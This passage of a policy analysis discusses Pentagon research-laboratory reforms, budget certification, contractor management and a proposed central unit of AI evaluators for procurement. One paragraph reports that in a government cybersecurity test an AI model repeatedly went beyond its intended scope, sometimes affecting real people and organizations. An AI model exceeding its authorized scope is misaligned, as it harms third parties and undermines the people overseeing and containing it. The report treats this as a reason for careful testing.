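The reviewers' next priority was raising the cost limit for quickly approved construction projects. Joseph Jewell, the assistant secretary who led the review, told DefenseScoop that a similar limit at the Energy Department had risen with inflation.

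The reviewers also wanted a searchable database of specialized facilities. Each service has its own laboratory, and Jewell said in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Lab Review Targets Bureaucratic Barriers to Military Tech* that these organizations could have made better use of one another's resources. A program manager who needs to test a vehicle in extreme cold, for example, may not know that the Army has a suitable chamber in Maryland. A second database would cover the Department's patents and other intellectual property, which it markets poorly to companies.

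A list of buildings is less useful to someone buying AI, because an Army office that wants to test an AI agent can rent computing power in many places but needs to find someone who has tested agents before. The database would help more if it also listed experts by what they have recently built or tested, especially since the reviewers found that laboratories describe the same AI work in different terms.

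### The power to certify budgets

The reviewers also wanted Congress to give the Pentagon's research office "budget certification" over science and technology. GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026) had suggested in February that Congress consider a broader version. The research undersecretary sets priorities for the whole Department, but each service proposes its own research budget. In the fiscal 2020 defense act, Congress took away the undersecretary's authority to set policy on, and supervise, how the Department allocates research money.

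The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the research undersecretary certify whether proposed research budgets are adequate. Suppose the Army wants to cut its AI research from $200 million to $120 million to pay for vehicles. It would have to send the proposed budget to the undersecretary before sending it to the Pentagon's comptroller. By January 31, the undersecretary would tell the Secretary of Defense whether the budget was adequate. If the undersecretary found it inadequate, the Secretary would have to inform Congress within 15 days of the president's budget request and explain what he proposed to do.

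The undersecretary could not restore the $80 million, but the Army could no longer make the cut quietly, and members of Congress would have an expert objection to cite when they wrote the final budget.

The House version covers only basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. The Pentagon requested more than $20 billion for these categories in fiscal 2026, out of nearly $180 billion for all research, development and testing. GAO's version would cover the whole amount. The difference matters to AI buyers because the House version leaves out most spending on prototypes, including more than $40 billion in the fiscal 2026 request.

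GAO based its case on the mismatch between the services' plans and the Department's. The Air Force's science and technology strategy dated from 2019, four years before the Department's latest one, and the Army's strategy did not address how to maintain the foundations for research. This is good evidence of poor coordination, but little evidence of how well the services judge products. The undersecretary also oversees the laboratories and has an interest in calling research budgets too small. Certification might protect a laboratory's AI team from a budget cut, but it would not put a member of that team on a source selection.

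The Pentagon had not begun to implement the review's recommendations when it published the report in June, according to Aerospace America, but promised to start "shortly". Jewell later told DefenseScoop that teams were working on each recommendation. He expected some to happen quickly because they needed only a policy change, while others required the Secretary or Congress to act. The Department also promised an implementation plan but gave no date.

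The House committee's bill still included budget certification when it went to the full House, along with a requirement to list test facilities across the country within 180 days, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. The House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22. A Senate motion to take up that chamber's version had failed eight days earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Congress had still not finished the act by early December. A speaker in the Congressional Record (2026) said in May that the House's separate construction spending bill strengthened investment in the laboratories, but that bill provided extra money for one year rather than a protected fund.

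### Outside management

Williams and Fischer doubted that the laboratories could recover under their present rules. They wanted the Pentagon to consider turning some of them into affiliated research centers (FFRDCs or UARCs), or having a contractor run them while the government kept the buildings. Contractors already run the Energy Department's nuclear weapons laboratories this way, including Los Alamos and Sandia, which are also FFRDCs. The scientists there work for the contractor, which can hire and set pay more freely, and a federal hiring freeze like the one in 2025 would not directly apply to them.

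The Defense Science Board's task force found that the defense laboratories worked under tighter restrictions than the alternatives it examined, but it did not recommend changing who ran them. Williams and Fischer suggested comparing the laboratories' performance by counting patents, as companies often do. Patent counts would help identify the most inventive laboratories, but not the ones that give buyers the best advice.

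The transition plan would let younger and mid-career employees move to the new organization, while senior staff stayed in government until they retired. This would protect pensions and probably reduce opposition, but the laboratory would eventually have no experienced government scientists. The Department would still own the building but would have to buy technical advice from the new organization's employees.

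The loss of independence would depend on who ran the laboratory. A university or non-profit company that accepted limits on competing with industry could give fairly neutral advice. Williams and Fischer's other example, Hughes Research Laboratories, is more worrying. In 1997 it became a limited liability company called HRL, with Boeing and General Motors as its members. HRL may do excellent research, but the Pentagon could hardly ask it to compare a Boeing proposal with a rival's. The Army ran into a similar problem when Boeing managed Future Combat Systems.

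Williams and Fischer also thought the Air Force had to decide whether its research laboratory existed mainly to invent things or to support purchases, a question that applies to any laboratory, whoever manages it. Their reason was that it would be wrong to hold a laboratory responsible for products that it had neither the authority nor the staff to deliver. They also noted that the best technical people were less attracted to supporting purchases than to laboratory work. A laboratory that dropped the support work might therefore recruit better scientists but give buyers less help.

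The fiscal 2026 defense act requires proposals and a plan for alternative ways to manage research programs at the Pentagon's research and test centers, including with universities, according to the Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*. Some of the association's members might want to run such programs.

### One unit of AI evaluators

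A central unit could lend specialists in attacking image detectors to program offices for a few weeks at a time. Most offices do not need one full-time, and the Pentagon could not find enough of them to give each office its own.

Suppose a central group had 40 evaluators who each worked 44 weeks a year. If they spent half their time building models and tests to keep their skills current, they would have 880 person-weeks left to help program offices. With two people working six weeks on each purchase, they could help with about 73 purchases a year. If each evaluator cost $300,000 a year in pay and overhead, the staff would cost $12 million a year, not counting computers. If the same 40 people were permanently spread across 100 program offices, at least 60 offices would have no evaluator.

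Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government team can test the most advanced models itself. It ran one cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 dozens of times, and in about a fifth of the runs the model went beyond the intended scope, behavior that a single run can easily miss.

A typical program office would struggle to do the same. It would need its own difficult test, rather than one chosen by the vendor, and staff with the time to run it repeatedly. Some of the institute's runs affected real people and organizations, which shows that even specialists can have trouble containing an agent. A team running its first such test could easily make a mistake and not notice.

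Military buying would require different work, however, because a buyer has to choose between products for a particular job at a particular price, whereas the British institute tests what a model can do. A Pentagon unit would need classified images, soldiers to try the software and evaluators with security clearances. It would have to finish before the contracting officer's deadline, treat every bidder alike and keep records that could withstand a legal challenge. Unlike the institute, which can publish a surprising result and let readers debate it, the unit would have to keep most of its findings secret to protect the bidders' designs.

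The Pentagon could probably set up the unit without waiting for Congress. The research undersecretary now oversees both the CDAO and the Test Resource Management Center, which is responsible for the Department's test ranges (Department of War, 2026). The test center would be a more neutral place for the unit. The CDAO knows more about AI, but it also supplies systems such as GenAI.mil, so its evaluators might have to compare a vendor's product with one their own office runs.

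A central unit would also be easier to damage than experts spread across many offices. An AI company could hire away most of a team of 40, much as industry did with the Naval Research Laboratory's fiber-optics group.

### Getting program offices to ask

The unit would achieve little if program managers avoided it. A manager may not realize that a vendor's test is weak, or may worry that outside experts will delay the schedule and report embarrassing problems. Charging for help would give managers another reason not to ask for it, so the Department should probably pay for the unit centrally.

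Advice can also have little effect when nobody has to act on it. The research undersecretary has been the chief technical adviser to the council of senior officers that reviews joint requirements, but an official told GAO that the undersecretary could not compel the council to follow this advice. Congress ordered a study, due by the end of 2022, on strengthening the role, but the Pentagon had not completed it by August 2025.

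The Pentagon could require program offices to contact the unit before issuing a solicitation for certain kinds of AI, such as software that recommends targets or agents that can change data on a military network. At that stage, the Army could still decide what to ask of bidders. To make the unit's findings harder to ignore, the source selection authority would have to explain in writing any decision to reject them, but would keep the final decision.

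The evaluators could give an office buying a meeting transcriber a short checklist and spend their time on purchases where a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse. A rule that covered every AI purchase would overwhelm them. They could also keep the record of lessons from past purchases that GAO wants the Department to collect.

### Which change would help AI buyers soonest?

| | Stronger laboratories | The review's budget and database reforms | Outside management | Central AI evaluation unit |
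|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to free directors from extra approvals, years for new buildings | Months for databases, at least one budget cycle for certification | Several years | Months, if it starts with existing staff |
| Cost | High if it includes new buildings | High for the construction fund, low for the rest | Uncertain, with a costly transition | Low next to a large AI contract |
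| Independence from sellers | Strong | Strong | Depends on who runs the laboratory | Strong, if the unit supplies no rival products |
| Closeness to source selections | Moderate, when buyers ask | Low | Low to moderate | High, if it joins before the solicitation |
| New law needed? | For a separate construction budget and a split senior service, but not for freeing directors | For the construction fund, higher project limit and certification | Probably, to convert a laboratory | Not to begin |

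A central unit would probably be the quickest way to bring technical experts into AI purchases. The undersecretary could start with a dozen people from the laboratories and the CDAO and assign them to the riskiest purchases under way. But this would take experts from laboratories that are already short of staff, so the Department would have to replace them or give up some research.

The unit would also depend on the slower reforms. Its evaluators would need somewhere with enough electricity and computing power to build models and attack them, and a laboratory is the obvious place. If they spent all their time reading proposals, their knowledge would be out of date within a few years. They could avoid this by dividing the year between the unit and a laboratory, as long as the laboratory's director had the authority to hire staff to cover for them.
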